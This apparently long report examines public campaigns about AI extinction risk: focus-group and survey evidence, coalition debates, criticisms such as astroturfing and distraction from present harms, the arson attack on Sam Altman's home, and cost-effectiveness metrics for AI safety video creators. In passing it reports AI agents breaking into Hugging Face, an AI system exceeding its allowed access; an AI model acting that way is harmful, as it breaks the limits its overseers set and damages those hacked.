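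The two studies differ in country, method and list, so they don't contradict each other outright, but they do make the advice to start with jobs look much less safe than the advice not to start with extinction. There was a hint of this in Seismic's own focus groups, where participants cared a great deal about work but seldom connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A worry that people blame on themselves is a poor basis for a movement, because anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial, and people get angry more easily at a company draining the local water supply than at their own outdated skills.

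In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which publishes studies and tools about reasoning, asked 403 people about 16 concerns and got yet another ranking, with misinformation, scams and authoritarian control at the top. Like the other rankings, this one depends on which concerns the researchers included. Its list left out data centres' effect on the environment and children's access to inappropriate content.

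All of them also came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which gave people an example they could picture if they lacked one before. Seismic's test was almost a year old when politicians in Britain and the United States were promoting bills to ban superintelligence.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers the moment of change. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage. Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women, in late July and in August. Both scripts began with present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, before turning to catastrophe. In July the script supported the section on catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings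 fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with a plain account of the break-in, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified and stopped treating the future risks as fearmongering.

It seems more likely that listeners doubted the risk until they heard evidence than that they were shielding themselves from the thought of death. The result gives each camp only partial support. Listeners took catastrophic risk seriously when someone described it plainly with a real case, as Soares would predict, but they had heard about their jobs and children first. Nobody tested the break-in without that introduction. Focus groups are small, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the risk sounds like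 science fiction. The size of the break-in's own effect is therefore unknown.

### Why the movement might need ordinary people

A campaign needs people who will turn up, however good its message is. In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer, a publication about AI, described the crowd as mostly men and nearly all white. A month earlier, about 300 people attended PauseAI's biggest protest so far, in London. The LessWrong post compares these turnouts with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, where more than 1,800 people signed to oppose a data centre and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because signing is easier than marching and stopping one building is easier than stopping an industry, but it gives some idea of what people are angry about.

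Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the people AI already hurts will fight hardest. McCoy argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money unless it joins forces with groups that have their own power. In this view, campaigns can still make the extinction argument, because job loss and surveillance are symptoms of unaccountable companies gathering power, and the same process ends in losing control to AI.

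John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". Transformer's article gives the example of a family in Ohio in which the father is uneasy about the new AI rules at work, a data centre is going up behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman wants campaigners to seek out people with worries like these, who could become allies even if they have read nothing about alignment. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he called burning down the laboratories a "proper reaction" to the AI race. He said he regretted the wording.

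Social Change Lab made a related argument in Waging Nonviolence (2025), listing grievances as the first thing a movement needs. It noted that fights over AI remained local and separate, unlike the many environmental causes that grew into a climate movement. Sherman describes AI safety as "islands" in need of an ocean. But people who defeat a data centre may be satisfied with that and not join a wider movement.

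### Whether the coalition would hold

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a popular movement would drop extinction risk, the issue it most needed to keep. In his view, the demands that draw crowds, such as moratoriums on data centres, are not necessarily good policy, and if a movement takes up everyone's causes, the law that passes may not address extinction. He also fears for the field's existing strengths, which are respected experts and broad but vague public support for regulation. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate anyway, and that whichever groups are organised by then will shape the law.

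Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a movement only about AI safety is a bad idea. They hope instead that outrage about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator with the staff and legal power to test a chatbot for harm to teenagers could later test other models for deception or for help with weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with how air quality, biodiversity and energy security became one agenda called "the environment". They admit that this may not happen, and that a campaign could stall at parental controls and warning labels.

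There is good reason to expect stalling, because each grievance has an easy fix that does nothing about superintelligence. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, responded to lawsuits over teenagers' deaths by barring under-18s from open-ended chat. A developer can move a data centre to another county. The LessWrong post reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders both proposed in June 2026 that the public should own stakes in AI companies. That might satisfy people who resent the concentration of wealth, but it would also give every voter a financial reason to want the companies to grow.

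The founder who wrote the post finds more hope in Britain's Online Safety Act. Campaigning after the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, helped produce the law, which ministers have since extended well beyond the original harm, most recently to chatbots. California's legislature regulated companion chatbots in the same session that it passed SB 53, which requires leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These cases show that a law can grow and that two can pass in the same session, but not that anger about the smaller harm produced action on the larger one, which the founder calls the least proven part of the argument.

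The coalition could split along political lines. A reader replying to Transformer warned that a movement built around left-wing causes would not move a right-wing administration, and suggested putting both unemployment and extinction in terms that conservatives already use. But Engagious's sequence of messages worked with both liberals and conservatives, though conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that China would ignore any limits the United States set for itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

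Engagious tested six American measures, and participants backed them whether or not they feared catastrophe. This is the best evidence so far that a campaign can win support for AI safety rules without first persuading people about extinction. The measures were government testing of AI systems, incident reporting, an emergency off-switch, tighter controls on chip exports, freedom for states to pass their own laws, and more local say over data centres. Several would help if an AI system got out of control, but none would forbid companies to build superintelligence. Engagious did not ask whether people drawn in by worries about jobs and children would also support such a ban.

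## The case against mass campaigns about extinction

Critics of these campaigns object for different reasons. Some think the prediction of extinction is groundless, so any money or worry devoted to it is wasted. Others think the risk may be real but object to what mass campaigns do to politics or to the people who hear the message. Some of the objections conflict, such as the claims that talk of extinction is the AI industry's best advertisement and that it is the reason people dislike AI. Both are unlikely to be true of the same audience.

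### Whether the prediction has any support

The sceptical experts in The Philadelphia Inquirer's April 2026 report saw no imminent danger to the human species because they thought the doomsday forecasts overestimated existing technology and underestimated the complexity of the real world. The Hugging Face break-in weakens their point about technology more than their point about complexity, since an AI system that turned on humanity would still need power, hardware and a way to deal with the people trying to stop it.

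A more durable version of the criticism is that nobody can know how likely extinction is. The estimates in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cover nearly the whole range. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton says 10% to 20%, but adds that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Weather forecasters can check their percentages against thousands of past days, but there are no past superintelligences to check these estimates against. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, so the forecasts are about machines that don't exist yet. On this view, a campaign that tells the public AI will very likely kill everyone is presenting a guess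 as a finding.

Campaigners can answer that ignorance doesn't make the danger small. LeCun's low estimate rests on no better method than Yampolskiy's high one. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. A researcher can give that answer and still say that science has not established the danger. Most people would not board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to MIRI's forecast than to the Center for AI Safety's more modest statement.

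### Extinction as a sales pitch

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon in a post that put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Anthropic was then weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

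Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, thinks extinction warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone means them to. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that companies that have raised so much money need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Customers who hear that AI could do this will assume it can also handle routine work such as answering emails. Serazio accepts that the danger may be real. The computer scientist Cal Newport is harsher, and called AI leaders' warnings misleading in a June 2026 PBS interview, *Doom Trolling* (2026).

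AI companies neither use fear in their advertisements nor welcome it when other people spread it, as they presumably would if they believed it sold their products. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, in spots where AI organises a book club or helps with a eulogy. Meta and OpenAI back super PACs that attack "doomers". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the laboratories as "in full panic" because they think the public dislikes AI. In a resignation post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon says that executives admit their fears in private and tone them down for the press. That is one former employee's word, but Hubinger's remark about having no plan would also be a poor way to sell a product.

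The argument still holds if the warnings are meant for investors and the commercials for customers. An investor may hear "this could kill us all" as a promise that the product will be very capable. Serazio points out that hundreds of billions of dollars went into AI after the open letter of March 2023. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT's success attracted the money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry.

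The sales-pitch argument explains the motives of the independent groups badly. MIRI and ControlAI have no AI model to sell and want governments to forbid the product that the warnings supposedly promote. The movement's funding complicates this a little, because its most influential funders, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, both invested early in Anthropic. The super PACs accuse the movement of promoting regulation that would favour that company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help the AI companies, but he sees "a real risk" that many advocates are too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

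But Serazio's claim is about effects, and a warning from a group with pure motives could still make AI look irresistible. Serazio interprets the culture and doesn't test this claim, which would require showing managers or investors an extinction warning and seeing whether they became keener to buy.

### Attention for present harms

The complaint that extinction draws attention away from present harms is older than most of the campaigns. In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial. Two of the most persistent critics, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, host the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In May 2026, after Bernie Sanders held an event on the existential threat of AI, Hanna was disappointed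 to find him "going deeper and deeper into the doomer space". In the clip they played, however, Sanders complained that the richest and most powerful people in the world were building a runaway train with no brakes. He was using the extinction claim to attack concentrated wealth, not drawing attention away from it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of whether individuals get distracted. The paper, published in PNAS by two political scientists at the University of Zurich, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential risks, another about immediate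 risks such as bias, and another about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would be similar across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. These are the effects of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale, with P values in brackets. The P values are corrected for the large number of hypotheses, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

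| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (0.00) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (0.00) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
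| Immediate harm would have a big impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Most ratings for immediate harm also rose slightly, though only one increase was significant. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings would have fallen. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance. Study 3 did not reproduce the drop, and its measure was better because each participant rated every statement, while earlier participants rated one chosen at random from each category. But half the people in Study 2 were British and nobody in Study 3 was, so a distraction effect in Britain remains possible. All groups in Study 3 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

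These experiments give good reason to doubt that reading about extinction immediately makes people less concerned about bias or job losses. They can't show what happens after a year of such stories, because participants read five headlines once and answered a single survey. The rating scales also let a person give both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a parliamentary committee can't spend the same afternoon on both superintelligence and biased hiring software. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), makes the same distinction between individuals' concerns and institutions' priorities, and finds that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas leave documented social and environmental harms less visible.

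There is less evidence about institutions. The philosophical analysis breaks the distraction claim into causal steps and questions each one. Talk of extinction would have to increase hype or make technology executives more prominent, and that would then have to weaken action on present harms. The analysis concedes that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could have this effect, but notes that companies express plenty of concern in public about immediate harms, which damage their brands. California passed laws on both chatbots and catastrophic risks in the same year, which also counts against the claim, though this is only one state in one year. Comparing committee hours or research grants from before and after May 2023 could provide more evidence.

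### Who pays for the movement

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI. The investor Marc Andreessen called the inner circle of AI doomerism "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". Both men accuse the movement of astroturfing, which means disguising a funded campaign as a spontaneous popular one.

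The money exists. Besides Moskovitz and Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute pays for media work. It has funded 30 projects that make content on AI safety, and plans to spend $100,000 a month. Andreessen was reacting to Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long boot camp for video creators in Berkeley. Transformer's article of the same name identifies MIRI as one of the camp's funders. "Dark money" usually means political spending by donors who stay hidden, which doesn't describe MIRI's share. But the article names no other funders of the camp, which one of its mentors called a "multi-million-dollar thing".

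Transformer put the charge to organisers and participants, and most of them were not bothered by it. "That does fit the technical definition", said one participant. Another compared the camp with the music business, where artists have always needed resources but succeed only if people connect with them. The organisers said they had tried hard to avoid indoctrination and had told participants that they need not post about AI at all. One organiser, Ronny Fernandez, would even have encouraged videos against taking extinction seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the camp's videos and never saw one. The organisers did not have to forbid such videos, because participants spent a month living among people they admired who were worried about extinction.

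The critics' side also pays for messages. When Andreessen made the remark, his venture capital firm had just finished an eight-week fellowship for content creators in San Francisco. Sacks has launched an AI super PAC. According to a Fox News headline, a new pro-AI group with support from Trump allies planned to spend $100 million on the midterm elections, roughly 80 times what the Future of Life Institute's media programme would cost in a year. This makes it unlikely that the safety movement owes its success to the size of its media budget, but it doesn't answer the charge of astroturfing, because both sides could be doing it.

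A bigger problem with Sacks's version is that if paid campaigners had manufactured the public's discontent, people should have been complaining about extinction. But most Americans' pessimism came from more immediate concerns, such as automation at work and damage to human relationships, according to April 2026 polls reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Extinction has since become a common fear, and one September poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI could seriously threaten humanity's existence. By then they had heard about the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, neither of which was the work of paid campaigners.

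The astroturfing charge is strongest when viewers can't tell that someone paid for a video. If the creator names the sponsor, the video is advertising, and viewers can give its message less weight.

### Turning AI policy into a fight between two camps

Merve Hickok, president of the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, which promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that the flood of money into opposing camps had polarised the field. Policymakers now see AI safety as something either to embrace or, like the Trump administration, to oppose. Hickok thinks this weakens policy just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. For example, a civil rights group that wants audits of hiring software may find that officials already regard every proposal to regulate AI as "doomer".

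Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute sees the opposite, calling AI "the only issue" on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders are fighting for the same thing. Both can be right, because Cumming is talking about left and right, while Hickok is talking about supporters and opponents of AI safety. An issue can unite people from both parties outside government and still divide officials sharply. The American bill to ban superintelligence lends some support to Hickok's view, since its two sponsors, Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar, are both on the left. Engagious's focus groups lend some support to Cumming's, since conservatives and liberals responded to much the same script.

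Hickok blames the money on both sides for the damage, and it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the campaigns. Technology companies would probably fight strict regulation even if nobody had mentioned extinction. A campaign that avoided every message its opponents might attack could say little. But a group that wants rules on biased software suffers from the quarrel no matter who started it, and Hickok's complaint is on behalf of such groups.

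Avoiding partisan messages also has a drawback, because a message that doesn't divide people may bore them. The organisers of the Berkeley boot camp picked participants with varied politics to avoid a polarising message. CJ the X, a video essayist who advised MIRI and mentored at the camp, told Transformer that this was the camp's weakness. CJ suspects that without a moral argument, such as that billionaires are evil or that AI undermines traditional families, the camp can reach only people who already agree with its founders.

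### Frightened parents

*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report, describes parents frightened by AI insiders' warnings about extinction. Molly Kinder was walking home from her children's school in Washington when she scrolled through the warnings and stopped in the street. She had worked at the Brookings Institution and founded an organisation on AI's effects on society, but says she reacted as a mother, not as an expert. *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of the story, also describes Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia. Before having a son three and a half years ago, Black thought for a long time about climate change but never about superintelligence. Now the fear is always on her mind, and she feels that a small group of people is holding everyone hostage. Other mothers look for support in online forums and wonder what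 it meant to bring children into this world.

These accounts show that the distress is real, but not how common it is, because reporters writing about frightened parents seek them out. It is also unclear whether the campaigns caused the distress. Kinder was reading posts by people who work in AI, after a summer in which AI agents had hacked a company. But campaigners do address parents directly. In 2025 The AI Risk Network started a podcast for "moms and dads" and advertised for a co-host who was a parent "gravely concerned about AI extinction risk".

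Fear led some of the same parents to take political action. A mother from North Carolina travelled to Washington to ask her representatives to stop AI development, and Kinder wants to see a group called something like "Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk". Campaigners alarm people to prompt this kind of action, but alarm doesn't help a parent who lies awake and sees nothing to do. Whether the distress is worth it depends mostly on whether the prediction is sound. People generally want a doctor to tell them about a real illness, however upsetting the news, but would be furious if a false alarm terrified them for a month.

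### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It started a small fire on the driveway gate and hurt nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly thrown a chair at the door and threatened to burn the building down. Industry insiders, including OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers".

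Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama was carrying a document of his own titled "Your Last Warning". According to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), it called for killing Altman and other AI executives and investors, and gave their addresses. The federal complaint, as Fortune (2026) reported, says the document discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". A Substack account in Moreno-Gama's name had also posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

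His lawyer, however, said that he had a history of autism and mental illness, and Associated Press (2026) quoted her as saying that he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder in May. By July the court had heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for mental health diversion, an alternative to ordinary prosecution. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that his lawyer was not seeking diversion at that stage and attributed his actions to acute psychosis.

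If the documents are his, fear of extinction was part of his thinking. He could still have been psychotic, because people in psychosis often build delusions from ideas they have met elsewhere. The documents don't show that the campaigns made him violent, or that he would have harmed nobody without them. We can't tell from one attack whether extinction warnings make violence more common among the millions of people who hear them. He also didn't need a campaign group to find the idea, since Altman himself had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement.

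Even so, Lehane has identified a real danger in the message. Someone who believes that a few named executives are about to kill everyone could come to see violence as self-defence. Campaigners instead ask for laws and treaties, which firebombing does not help to secure. Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack, according to The Business Journal (2026). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". The Center for AI Safety had already parted ways with John Sherman over his remarks about burning down laboratories.

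## Paid creators, and how reach is measured

ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views for everything it posted in 2025 and the first months of 2026. One video that the group paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's science show, drew 1.8 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported these figures in April 2026. This gap is why campaigners now put so much of their effort into reaching other people's audiences. They can sponsor a single video, pay a creator for a year, or train new creators and hope that some of them attract large audiences. It is harder to tell what their spending has bought when they have less control over the content.

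### What the money buys

For sponsored videos, campaigners mostly approach science educators and people who already post about AI, including the hosts of Veritasium, a channel with more than 20 million subscribers. Sponsors' influence over the content varies. For the *RA x ControlAI video*, one of Rational Animations' writers worked with Andrea Miotti of ControlAI on a script adapted from *The Compendium*, and ControlAI gave several rounds of feedback. The video's argument was close to ControlAI's own. Green gave his viewers a wider mix of views by also interviewing critics of AI companies' hype on his personal channel, without a sponsor.

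The Future of Life Institute's media programme gives longer-term grants and prefers creators who will make AI safety a regular part of their output. Its *Digital Media Accelerator* page suggests, for example, a TikTok account for daily AI news or a short series on jobs from an education channel. Since September 2026 the programme has given priority to harmful incidents, loss of control and the race to replace human workers. The institute therefore influences the subject but leaves the script to the creator. It requires creators to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". This partly answers the charge of astroturfing, but a line in a video's description may satisfy the rule even if few viewers read it.

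Akshyae Singh and Austin Chen started the Frame Fellowship to find new communicators, and its first 11 fellows spent eight weeks in San Francisco from January to March 2026. *The Frame Fellowship*, a listing for applicants, offered flights, housing, meals and a stipend. In return, 60% of what fellows posted during those weeks had to deal with AI's effects on society. Posts about automation at work counted as much as posts about catastrophe, so the rule set how often fellows discussed AI without dictating what they said about it.

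Singh reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (2026) that the fellows made more than 260 pieces, which drew an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 each. Afterwards, 60% of the fellows received funding, contracts or partnerships from groups such as ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation. A fellow who hopes for such a contract has a reason to please these groups, even if nobody edits the videos. The second cohort, 14 people who met for ten weeks from September, tied some creators more closely to such groups. In Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* (2026), one is assigned to the Center for AI Safety to turn its research into popular videos, and another to a research training programme that wants more applicants.

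Singh also tried to pay small creators by results. *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program* (Singh, 2025) offered $100 for a video with 5,000 to 50,000 views in its first week, $200 for up to 100,000 and $400 above that. Singh's team would supply talking points and check each video before publication. Singh put the cost of the lowest tier at $2 to $4 per thousand views, but a video that only just reached 5,000 would cost $20 per thousand. Paying by the view also rewards whatever people click on, and one early example was about whether AI would choose Christians or atheists. With six days left to raise at least $10,000, the proposal had raised nothing.

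Plz Don't Kill Us, the July 2026 boot camp that MIRI partly funded, gave creators nearly all control over the content of their videos. Almost 60 creators, many of them beginners, lived rent-free at a Berkeley venue for the month. Each had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave. The videos could be about any subject and didn't have to mention AI, but they couldn't be "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel. The organisers wanted creators to win the trust of their own audiences first, and hoped to build a network of well-known people they could call on later.

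One organiser told Transformer that he hoped for more views per dollar than advertising would have bought. The most viewed video on the camp's feed was a joke about a best friend and an ex-boyfriend. Most participants never went viral, but Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator, got more than 6 million views for a TikTok that debunked misinformation about how much water data centres use. Despite its reach, the video may have hurt the campaign against AI companies, because environmental damage was the most effective argument in Social Change Lab's British trial. Avalon Warren, who has 1.3 million followers for videos about hair and fashion, is a better argument for the camp. Warren posted about the break-in at Hugging Face, which few of those followers would have looked for news about.

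### Counting viewer-minutes

To compare such different projects, funders need a common unit. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed one. Their subtitle, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, refers to GiveWell, which compares global health charities by how much good they do per dollar. The basic unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of a video watched by one person. Abramovitch and Chen multiply it by three scores for quality and divide by cost:

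Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length in minutes × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment of message) ÷ cost

- Share watched is the part of the video that an average viewer sees. Abramovitch and Chen used creators' own data where they could get it, and otherwise mostly assumed 33%.
- Audience is how much it matters to reach these viewers. A random human being scores 1, and most audiences should fall between 1 and 10. Abramovitch suggests that an audience consisting only of the American president might score a billion.
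- Fidelity combines how important the message is with how well the video conveys it. The yardstick is an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about a decade. If you would swap five minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores 0.2.
- Alignment of message has nothing to do with aligning AI. It is how closely the message matches what the person doing the scoring wants viewers to hear, from 1 down to −1 for the exact opposite. Someone who most wants people to take up careers in AI safety, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give a pause video 0.5.
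- Cost includes the market value of unpaid work, minus what the channel earns from advertising and sponsors.

William Kiely, a reader, tried the first part on *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film about superintelligence. It had 507,000 views, and Kiely assumed that people watched a third of it on average:

507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

4,563,000 ÷ $20,000 = 228 viewer-minutes per dollar

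The $20,000 is a prize the film won, and Kiely did not know whether it covered production and Shepherd's time. If the true cost was twice as high, the result falls to 114 viewer-minutes per dollar. Kiely also left out the quality scores. At a cost of $20,000, an audience score of 4, fidelity of 0.5 and full alignment give 456 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Lowering the audience score to 2 and fidelity to 0.1 gives about 46.

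Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Drew Spartz's channel, AI Species, and Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, scored highest. Both earn money, which raises their scores a lot because the formula subtracts revenue from costs. Abramovitch put Cognitive Revolution's costs at $750,000 and its revenue at $500,000, so the formula divides by only $250,000. Dividing by the full cost would cut its score by two thirds. Rational Animations had the most views of any channel but came eighth because it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined.

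Advertising buys much less viewing time per dollar than these figures. Promoting a video on YouTube buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, as does a 30-second Super Bowl spot that costs $8 million and reaches 120 million American viewers. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10. These are raw minutes, whereas the 150 to 300 includes the quality scores. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* gives a fairer comparison, a raw figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar for AI safety video. That is still more than ten times what advertisements buy, even though the advertising figures leave out the cost of making the advertisement.

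Mox, a San Francisco workspace, cited Abramovitch and Chen's figure to argue for a three-month creator fellowship, which it called a chance for "attention arbitrage". Chen had a stake too. In an introduction in the newsletter of Manifund, a funding platform, Chen wrote that videos on AI safety were among the platform's most popular projects and that Manifund might run a fellowship for creators. A few months later, Chen helped start Frame. These interests are a reason to check the calculations, which Abramovitch and Chen made easy by publishing their spreadsheet and inviting readers to enter their own scores.

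### How one score changes the ranking

Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok and later became a Frame fellow, took up the invitation. The first version credited the clips with about a tenth of their real watch time. With Trazzi's corrected total of 4.15 million minutes and Abramovitch's estimate of $26,000 for costs, the clips produced 160 raw viewer-minutes per dollar. Trazzi scored the audience at 3 and the alignment at 0.75. Keeping those two scores fixed, everything depends on fidelity:

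| Fidelity score | Who proposed it | Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Abramovitch | 36 |
| 0.45 | Trazzi, revised | 162 |
| 0.9 | Trazzi, at first | 324 |

A single opinion can move the clips from far below the good channels to above them. Abramovitch thought that short extracts from other people's interviews conveyed a message poorly. Trazzi replied that most of the watch time came from clips several minutes long, which made the point more crisply than an average minute of a podcast. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda found a score of 0.9 hard to believe for anything on TikTok, where people scroll idly, and Trazzi halved it after comparing it with the scores of other channels. Abramovitch and Chen never expected people to agree on these scores, and Chen regarded the estimates as "made-up numbers" that were useful as a starting point.

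The audience score matters even more for public campaigns. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety creators, and every one thought of Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. Miles's audience therefore got a 12, compared with 4 for Rational Animations. But Abramovitch met nearly all of these people at Mox and another San Francisco gathering, and Trazzi pointed out that for years Miles had been almost the only person doing this kind of work on YouTube.

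The score also fits recruitment better than campaigning. In the forum discussion, Abramovitch wrote that reaching a poor computer science student at MIT mattered more than reaching a mid-level property developer in Miami. That makes sense for recruiting safety researchers, but a campaign for a law needs the developer's vote as much as the student's and should score the two about equally. Doing so would remove a threefold advantage that Miles has over Rational Animations based on audience alone.

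The basic cost and viewing figures were disputed too. Abramovitch had assumed that Miles's videos cost $1 million and earned 31.6 million viewer-minutes. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants, that his own channel had 46 million viewer-minutes, and that his appearances on the channel Computerphile added an estimated 97 million. He calculated that he was 12 to 15 times as cost-effective as the spreadsheet showed. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the salary Miles had given up, and another commenter noted that Miles had spent some of the grants on other projects.

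### Whether a minute is the right thing to count

Abramovitch and Chen concluded that ordinary YouTube videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than either short clips or long podcasts. Jeff Kaufman objected that the poor result for short clips followed almost directly from counting minutes. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour in depth, because a good speaker says the most important things first. The second option scores higher, however, with 240 million viewer-minutes to 200 million. Abramovitch was unsure which of the two to choose, but would take 5 or 6 million hour-long viewings over the 100 million short ones, and thought a viewing's value grew only slightly more slowly than its length. If value instead grew with the square root of the time watched, the 100 million short viewings would be worth more than four times as much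 as the 4 million long ones.

Michael Dickens, who also doubted that the hundredth minute of viewing matters as much as the first, ranked the channels again in several ways, two of which appear below. The combined score is the geometric mean of a channel's views per dollar and viewer-minutes per dollar, each relative to the average for all ten channels.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
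|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

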